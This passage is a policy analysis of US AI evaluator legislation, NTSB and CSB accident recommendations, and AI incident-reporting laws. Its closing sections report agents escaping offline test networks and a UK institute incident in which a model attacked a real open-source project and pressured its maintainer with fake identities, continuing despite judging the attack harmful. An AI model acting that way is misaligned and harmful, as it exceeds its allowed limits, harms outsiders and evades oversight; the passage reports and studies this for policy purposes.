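An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the Senate was right. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories over two years. About half of them had randomly chosen auditors who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely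 that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating a measurement of smoke is also much easier than repeating a month of tests on a frontier model. And if only a few IVOs existed, a random draw could give a developer one that knew little about biology, though the bill would let that IVO hire a specialist. Those problems seem easier to manage than an evaluator's fear of losing its only client. If officials could instead pick evaluators freely, an administration could send lenient ones to companies it liked.

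### When a developer ignores its evaluator

Suppose an IVO finds that the filters on a model's biology answers are easy to bypass, and recommends withholding the model from new customers. Under the July text, this is only a recommendation. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the IVO must give an opinion on that reply. The bill has no clear penalty for a developer that replies on time that it will do nothing. Its fines of up to $1 million a day apply to companies that deny access, miss a deadline or mislead officials.

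The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This clause probably refers to evaluators' own mistakes, because it is in a list of rules about licensing evaluators. An official could still read it as permission to order a developer to fix its safeguards, but a developer that objected to the order would argue in court that the clause covers only evaluators.

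The government can restrict a model only when the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order can last up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and the developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. This resembles the compromise that the Alpine Securities case suggested, since a public official has to sign the order.

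Many models would pose a danger more serious than a safeguard that needs fixing but less immediate than a catastrophe about to happen. If the biology filters are weak but nobody seems to be planning an attack, the Secretary may struggle to call the risk imminent. In such cases the bill relies mainly on publicity. Customers would see that an evaluator had found the safeguards inadequate, and an ignored warning could count heavily against the developer in a lawsuit after an accident, since the immunity protects only the IVO. These pressures may be enough to restrain a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but they would have less effect on one that expected to win the whole market by releasing first.

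Fathom supports the bill but asked for the same gap to be closed. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix identified weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The power to order a fix should belong to the Under Secretary, with the IVO supplying the evidence. If a private evaluator could issue binding orders, a developer could argue that Congress had handed government power to a private firm, as opponents of FINRA and the horse-racing authority did.

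### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Politico had reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes Politico described. The new version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI with little human help) and have it audited. The bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

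The change on state laws could matter a great deal for revision. Under the July text, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, independent verification or incident reports about catastrophic risk. If the federal system proved weak, California could not require a second evaluation. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticised the July bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, supported the July bill because its sponsors had narrowed its effect on state laws since the discussion draft.

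If the federal law became only a minimum, a state could act when the Under Secretary did not. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, but a state could try a stricter test and give federal officials evidence about whether it worked.

The first things to check in the new text's verification system are who assigns the evaluator and whether an official can order a correction. If the developer still chose its own IVO and could ignore the IVO's advice, stricter incident reporting would mostly help the government learn about failures after they happened.

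### Other ways to use evaluators

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register but would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called the bill's provision on state laws "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it.

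Registration would let new evaluators start work sooner, which could help while good ones are scarce, and officials couldn't use licences to favour friends. But if an evaluator kept using an obsolete test, the agency would have no licence to revoke. The government would have to rely on the developer to hire a better evaluator, and the developer might be happy with a test that its models always passed. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards, which is a big advantage if a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

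California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is an earlier version of the licensing idea. In its original form, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and could withdraw approval if technology made their methods obsolete. Developers could choose whether to take part, whereas the FRONTIER Act imposes a duty. As an incentive, certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

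That reward could attract companies to certification without the need for a large regulator, but it could also make them less careful, because a certified developer would have less to lose in court from a danger the certifier missed. The FRONTIER Act gives the legal protection to the evaluator instead, so the developer still has a reason to worry about problems outside the IVO's tests.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government to run the decisive tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

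| Proposal | Who evaluates | Government control over the evaluator | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | IVO that the developer chooses | Licence | Recommendations, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluator | Registration | Court order if the government proves an imminent risk |
| SB 813, original version | Approved private body | Approval | No certificate, and so no protection from lawsuits |
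| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Direct | Release generally waits until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |

Gottheimer's bill handles corrections best, because a developer would usually have to make them before releasing a model. But if the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the quality of the review would depend on the agency's staffing. A law could combine the two approaches: the agency would review classified matters such as cyber weapons, and licensed evaluators would review the rest. Someone outside the agency would still need to check its methods.

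### Prospects in Congress

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and to the Science Committee for the parts under its jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

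The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects some AI bills to draw bipartisan support but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

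Assessments would also be slow to start if the July text passed. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client on 1 April 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 April 2029 to retain one. The first report might not arrive until October 2029, 27 months after enactment. The bill also sets no deadline for the first licence, so an administration that disliked the law could keep every developer free of the duty to retain an IVO by finding no evaluator qualified for a licence.

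## Getting accident recommendations adopted in transport and the chemical industry

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that found a weak safeguard could usually only recommend a repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has also relied on recommendations since 1967. It sends them to airlines, regulators and standards committees, which don't have to follow them. Most eventually do, though it has sometimes taken decades.

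### From a crash to a closed recommendation

On 4 September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane dived into the water at Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. NTSB investigators found that a device controlling the angle of the tail had come apart in flight because a small lock ring was missing. They also found that maintenance practices and instructions could let mechanics overlook such a mistake.

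The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company rewrote its manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they take the device apart. It also clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals that made mistakes more likely. The NTSB closed the three recommendations on 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives the usual time to closure as "several years".

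The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. Section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code legally requires a reply within 90 days from the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation, railway and road safety regulators. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of a recommendation, part of it or none, and give a timetable for anything it agrees to do. The department can refuse any recommendation, as long as it gives detailed reasons. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and reply in a free online database.

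The NTSB's board members then give the recommendation a status, which they update as the recipient acts or fails to act. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen, of which these matter most:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider |
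| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the NTSB asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient achieved the same aim in another way |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the NTSB that the change was unnecessary or wouldn't work |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation replaces this one |

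A refusal can take years to become final. In 2019 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that it had dealt with the problem by requiring more operators to have a safety management system. The NTSB disagreed, because some tours could still fly under looser rules. In 2025 it closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. Both agencies' reasons are now public, but the exception for those tours remains.

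### What the adoption rate counts

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 with an acceptable result and 12 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of 90 percent. Its website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, with no explanation for the difference, but the rate is similar at 88 percent.

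These percentages leave out every recommendation that is still open. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, scored 100% in 2025, with five recommendations closed as acceptable and none as unacceptable. But another 38 recommendations to the FRA were open with an unacceptable response. The transport regulators and the Coast Guard together had 197 such recommendations.

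NTSB policy gives recipients three to five years to act on a recommendation, according to Progressive Railroading. After that, the NTSB should close the recommendation as unacceptable unless it sees progress or considers the issue important enough to keep open. A regulator can therefore resist an important recommendation for many years without lowering the adoption rate.

The rate also gives easy and difficult changes the same weight. In 2025 the Passenger Vessel Association satisfied one recommendation by telling its members about a fire on a Boston passenger ship and the lessons from it. A recommendation to redesign an aircraft would count the same. Acceptable alternatives also count as successes. This is reasonable because the recipient may know a better solution, but the NTSB itself decides whether an alternative is good enough.

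Some regulators do much worse than the average. The FAA had nine acceptable closures and six unacceptable ones in 2025. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had ended as unacceptable or superseded. That figure somewhat overstates the FAA's resistance, because the NTSB can supersede a recommendation that the FAA hasn't refused. The FRA did worse in another analysis by journalists, which found that it had acted on only five of 81 recommendations (Trains, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*, 2026).

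Someone judging a safety investigator should therefore ask for the median time to adoption and the number of old recommendations still open, as well as the percentage adopted.

### Fifty years of automatic train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch set the wrong way. American railways finished installing it in 2020, 51 years after the first accident that led the NTSB to ask about automatic control.

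In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, after the crew of one failed to wait for the other. Four people died and 43 were injured, according to NTSB (2019). In 1970 the NTSB recommended that the FRA "study the feasibility" of automatic control at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The FRA did some research and replied that the best system would be too expensive. The FRA did not require railways to install anything, but the NTSB closed the recommendation as "acceptable action", so its first attempt counts as a success.

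In *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, Schanoes, a former railway manager, disputes the NTSB's claim that it had called for PTC since then. He points out that the NTSB asked only for a study, and that modern PTC relies on satellite positioning, which civilians couldn't readily use until the 1990s. He is right about the wording, but railways already had simpler equipment that could slow or stop a train. Schanoes notes that the railway installed some on the Darien line without waiting for the FRA.

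The NTSB's later requests were more ambitious. In 1990 it put train control on its first Most Wanted List, a public list of its priorities. Meanwhile the accidents continued:

| Date | Accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | A commuter train hits an Amtrak train near Silver Spring, Maryland | 11 |
| October 2003 | A Metra commuter train in Chicago derails at 68 mph where the limit is 10 mph | None, but 47 injured |
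| July 2005 | Two freight trains collide head-on at Anding, Mississippi | 4 |
| September 2008 | A commuter train hits a freight train at Chatsworth, California | 25 |

Cost was the main obstacle to requiring positive train control (PTC). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) planned to require PTC only where an analysis showed that the benefits exceeded the costs. In a 1994 letter, the National Transportation Safety Board warned that the FRA might never reach that finding unless it also counted business benefits and a more realistic value for avoiding lawsuits. In 2004 the FRA again found that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits, according to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*.

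The FRA had a reasonable case. *Trains* (2021) reported that between 1969 and 2019 the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, in which 305 people died and 6,883 were injured. The Transportation Department now values preventing a death at about $13 million, so preventing all of these, about six a year, would be worth about $80 million a year, or $1.6 billion over 20 years. The system cost more than $10 billion. Counting injuries, damage and toxic spills would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The business benefits were also smaller than the NTSB had hoped. A more elaborate system could have let railways run more trains and save fuel, but by 2018 no American railway was installing one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018).

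A commuter train crash at Chatsworth on 12 September 2008 changed the politics of rail safety. The engineer was texting and went past a red signal. The crash killed 25 people and injured 102. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and the president signed it 34 days after the accident.

The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required positive train control (PTC) by 31 December 2015 on lines that carry passengers and on busy freight lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale. The law specified what the system had to do but left the technical design open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015). The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to evaluation methods.

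The railways couldn't meet the deadline, so Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve too fast at DuPont, Washington, on a line where PTC wasn't yet working, and three people died. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

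The NTSB's advocacy helped by giving Congress a developed remedy and a long list of accidents that the remedy would have prevented. The NTSB issued 82 recommendations during these investigations, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. But it couldn't change the FRA's cost test or make dozens of railways buy equipment that had to work together. Congress did both, at a cost the FRA would not have accepted. James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, said it took a "tombstone mentality" to get Congress to act.

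On 14 January 2021 the NTSB announced that it would close three key recommendations on installing positive train control (NTSB 2021). One of them, made to the freight railway CSX, came from the Silver Spring collision almost 25 years earlier and also counts as acceptable action.

### When the recipient writes standards

The NTSB also sends recommendations to standards bodies. After a fire in the engine room of a New York ferry in December 2022, it asked the American Bureau of Shipping, which writes construction rules for ships, to prevent dangerous pressure in fuel pipes. By November 2025 the Bureau was changing its rules and the international association of such bodies had published guidance for its members, though no law required either to act.

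The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates major chemical accidents, has more experience with standards bodies that resist recommendations. Congress created it in 1990, modeled on the NTSB, and it began work in 1998. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026).

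On 7 February 2010, workers were finishing the Kleen Energy gas-fired power station in Middletown, Connecticut. They cleaned the new fuel pipes by blowing natural gas through them at high pressure and letting it escape outside. The gas collected near the building and exploded, killing six people and injuring about 50.

In June 2010 the CSB asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to amend its fuel gas code, NFPA 54. The code exempted power stations, and the CSB wanted it to cover them and to require safer ways of cleaning pipes, such as compressed air, in place of flammable gas. The NFPA instead made the change the CSB wanted in a separate standard, NFPA 56, which prohibits cleaning pipes with flammable gas. It issued NFPA 56 in August 2011, 14 months after the request, using a fast procedure for provisional standards.

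The CSB had less success making the ban compulsory. Connecticut banned the practice at power stations in 2011, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, never issued the national rule that the CSB had also requested. Outside Connecticut, builders must follow NFPA 56 mainly where a state, a customer or an insurer requires it, although OSHA can cite it as evidence that a danger is well known.

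On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent, formed a cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

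The CSB made several requests to the American Petroleum Institute (API), which represents oil companies and also writes their technical standards. In October 2005 the CSB asked it for guidance on keeping occupied trailers away from hazardous areas. API published the guidance in June 2007, and the CSB accepted it.

In March 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to develop two more standards together, one on measuring safety performance and one on fatigue. The union left both committees in 2009, complaining that industry had too many votes. API published both documents without the union in April 2010. The CSB judged the fatigue document unacceptable.

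| | Pipe cleaning | Trailers | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NFPA | API | API and the union |
| What the CSB asked for | Safer methods in place of flammable gas | Trailers away from hazardous areas | Limits on hours and days of work |
| What the recipient wrote | A ban on cleaning with flammable gas | Zones around each unit, with light wooden trailers barred from the nearest | Mostly advice, allowing up to 14 twelve-hour shifts in a row during maintenance shutdowns |
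| Time from request to publication | 14 months | 20 months | 37 months |

The difference between API's trailer guidance and its fatigue guidance probably has more to do with cost than with API's general attitude to the CSB, since API wrote both after the same accident. A refinery only has to move a trailer once, but to limit overtime it has to employ extra staff year after year, and API's members would have to pay them. Power station builders could switch to compressed air fairly cheaply, and they didn't control the NFPA.

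The CSB was also less precise in its fatigue request. It asked for limits without proposing any, so API could publish a very high limit and say it had responded. If the CSB had asked for a maximum of seven 12-hour shifts in a row, API might have refused, but everyone would have seen the refusal.

### What makes adoption more likely

These cases suggest that a recommendation is more likely to be adopted when it is specific, the recipient is able to carry it out and has a deadline for replying, it is publicized, and a regulator is ready to act. A few accidents are not enough to establish a general rule.

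The midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 shows the value of the first two. An Army helicopter hit an airliner, and 67 people died. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about a single helicopter route that passed too close to a runway's approach path, and the Transportation Secretary acted immediately. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 and issued 50 recommendations, many of them broader. Six months later, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the serious gaps.

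One of the 50 recommendations would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. In simulations, the equipment could have warned pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. In July 2026 the House and Senate had competing bills and had not agreed on a final version.

A deadline for replying makes it harder to ignore a recommendation. The Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, 180 days to answer the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), but it sets no deadline for private companies. In 2023 the CSB sent five recommendations to Yenkin-Majestic, an Ohio resin manufacturer, about a 2021 explosion that killed one worker. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges over the explosion. The CSB wrote again nine days later and got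 no answer, Processing Magazine reported in *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*.

Publicity is harder to assess. The CSB's animated videos of accidents had more than 6.4 million views on YouTube in the year to September 2026, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB's BP-Husky Safety Video Surpasses 500,000 Views*. Engineers who watch them may change how they work, but view counts don't show how many do. Publicity for train control worked best when Congress was already considering a bill.

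Companies may not follow good guidance. In 2019, fires at three American chemical and fuel sites burned for days or weeks because workers couldn't safely reach the valves that would have cut off the fuel. Charles Barbee, director of recommendations at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), said companies had not consistently followed existing guidance on remote shut-off equipment, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use* (November 2026). He called for industry standards and federal regulations to require the equipment.

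A willing regulator may still have to show that a rule is worth its cost. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in 90 of the FAA recommendations for which the NTSB had classed the response as unacceptable. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that his agency had to weigh costs and benefits, while the NTSB could recommend whatever it liked. Investigators could make refusal harder by publishing their own cost estimate for a change.

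A useful recommendation for an AI standard would specify the clause to change and the new wording. A committee could make almost any revision in response to "Improve the hacking test" and report success, but it would find "Raise the number of trials from 60 to 1,170" much harder to evade. The law could require the regulator to reply within 90 days, and to propose its own rule if the committee refused without a good reason.

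### Why investigators can't give orders

Since persuasion is slow, legislators could let accident investigators order changes themselves. The main objection is that investigators would then learn less, because an engineer who skipped an inspection is less likely to admit it to someone who can fine the company. American law helps keep investigation separate from penalties by keeping the NTSB's accident reports, and the CSB's findings and recommendations, out of lawsuits for damages.

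Investigators who aren't looking for violations can also ask wider questions. According to Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA quoted by WTOP News, OSHA and the EPA mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB can look at causes that no rule covers. After a toxic leak killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB blamed poor planning, poor communication and delayed maintenance. Such findings are especially useful for revising standards, because accidents can happen even when everyone follows the rules.

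Investigators may also need to criticise the regulator, which is why Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in 1974. If the NTSB wrote the FAA's rules, it would have to investigate its own work. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers properly, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

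The argument about candour is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it by comparing similar investigators with and without enforcement powers. Witnesses still have reason to be careful, because prosecutors can bring charges over the same accident, as they did against Yenkin-Majestic. Investigators therefore need the power to demand documents and testimony, which the NTSB and the CSB have.

Regulators should still have the power to order changes. Investigators often concentrate on one accident and don't have to weigh the cost of preventing it, so somebody else should decide whether their advice becomes law. With the cold-weather power standard, for example, a joint inquiry made recommendations and FERC ordered NERC to improve the standard. An accident board for AI, which some people have proposed, could likewise stay out of enforcement if a regulator had to respond to its recommendations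 and had the power to act.

### The attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

An investigator that can't punish anyone may also struggle to defend its budget. On 30 May 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the CSB's funding. Joselow reported in *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency* that the CSB would have closed by October 2026 under the proposal. The White House argued that the CSB duplicated work by the EPA and OSHA, but Barab and other defenders of the agency dispute this.

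Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) open. In July 2025, a Senate committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that gave the CSB $14.4 million, while the House version gave it $8.2 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) reported that the final law provided $14 million for the 2026 financial year.

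The administration tried again in April 2026. This was the sixth attempt since 2017, by Safety+Health's count, and Congress had rejected the first five. A House subcommittee again approved only $8.2 million. On 26 May, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB started an investigation within a day. On 3 June the full House committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), though both chambers and the president still had to agree.

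The CSB was still working in November 2026, but with limited resources. A former board member said in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* that its budget had been flat since 2023 while prices rose. Three of its five seats were vacant in late May, according to a member of Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*. The president nominates members, so an administration that can't persuade Congress to close the CSB can still leave seats empty.

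## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Accident investigators such as the NTSB and the CSB rarely have trouble learning of an accident, because crashes and explosions quickly make the news. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, only a few engineers at its developer may ever know. Investigating AI incidents therefore depends on laws that require developers to report them. These laws differ most on whether developers must report incidents in which nobody was hurt.

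### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Under both, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

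California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition.

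The proposed FRONTIER Act covers similar events but drops the condition that theft of the weights or loss of control must hurt someone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted the same difference in the sponsors' earlier draft, which gave developers 15 days to report. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives shortens this to 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

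### An escape that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a network that should have no internet connection. The agent gets online anyway, reads a few pages on an outside website and does nothing else. Engineers notice two hours later and shut it down.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the developer report this escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Probably not |
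| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure | No |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only if the agent deceived its developer |
| RAISE Act | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only if the agent deceived its developer |
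| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if lives are in danger | Probably |

Under California's rule, a company might have to report an agent that escaped by lying to the company's monitoring system, but would not have to report one that escaped through an open connection, even if the second escape revealed a worse hole in its defences. New York's legislature first passed a broader text in 2025, which covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of disaster. The final version was closer to California's.

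The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the escape as a "loss of control", a term it doesn't define. The developer could argue that it never lost control because its engineers could always switch the agent off. The Under Secretary could prevent that argument with a rule that counts any contact an agent makes with a system outside the boundary its operators set as a loss of control.

In a similar incident at OpenAI in September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and when it resumed in October, it cut off their internet access during training. OpenAI announced the incident itself, but a less open company could have fixed the connection without telling anyone.

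The main objection to reporting harmless escapes is the number of reports. If a developer runs 100,000 tests a month and an agent escapes in one of every 1,000, officials would receive 100 reports a month from that company alone. A law could require a report within 72 hours only when an agent contacts someone else's system, and let developers list the other escapes every quarter. The FRONTIER Act already requires larger developers to send quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so they could include the list in those summaries.

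### Where the chain stops

After reporting an incident under Article 73, the company must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission. These duties will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

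For general-purpose models, signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office an analysis of the cause, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office can then demand information or evaluate the model. Neither Article requires anyone to publish the findings. If an incident shows that a harmonised standard is inadequate, someone still has to make a new request or a formal objection, and both processes are slow.

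The American laws lead to even less investigation. California's emergency office must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 doesn't require it to look into the cause. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. New York's new office will also report every year and can write rules, but it doesn't have to change them after an incident.

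The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, and would allow review of reports from members of the public. From January 2028, Congress and the president would receive a yearly summary that combined and anonymised the incidents. Officials could also demand a new assessment after an incident, which is the closest any of these laws comes to an outside investigation. But the same evaluator that missed the problem might carry out the new assessment, and only the few largest developers would have an evaluator.

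The bill requires a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks. A small amendment could connect this review to incident reports by requiring the Under Secretary to state, for each type of incident reported that year, which rule should have prevented it and whether that rule needs to change.

### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which the company offers only to approved organisations.

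In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

None of the laws would clearly have required a report. AISI is an evaluator, and the reporting duties fall on developers. Nobody was injured, and Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not Anthropic, so California's clause on deception wouldn't apply. The FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" provision comes closest to covering the incident, but the act doesn't define the term. If evaluators are to test the most dangerous models with the filters off, they should have the same duty to report as developers.

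In its first report, AISI blamed its own test for part of the problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.

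### Running the accident again

On 23 October AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation into alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its operators intend and respects their limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Unlike crash investigators, they could repeat the accident hundreds of times with a few facts changed.

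An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran the simulation 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225 runs per model.

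Once the summary contained about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

An evaluation standard therefore has to require tests of what a model does during a long and difficult task, rather than rely on asking the model what it would do or whether an action is wrong.

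Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained a file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. They found no clearly bad arguments for treating the maintainer as real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they didn't have the training records needed to confirm it.

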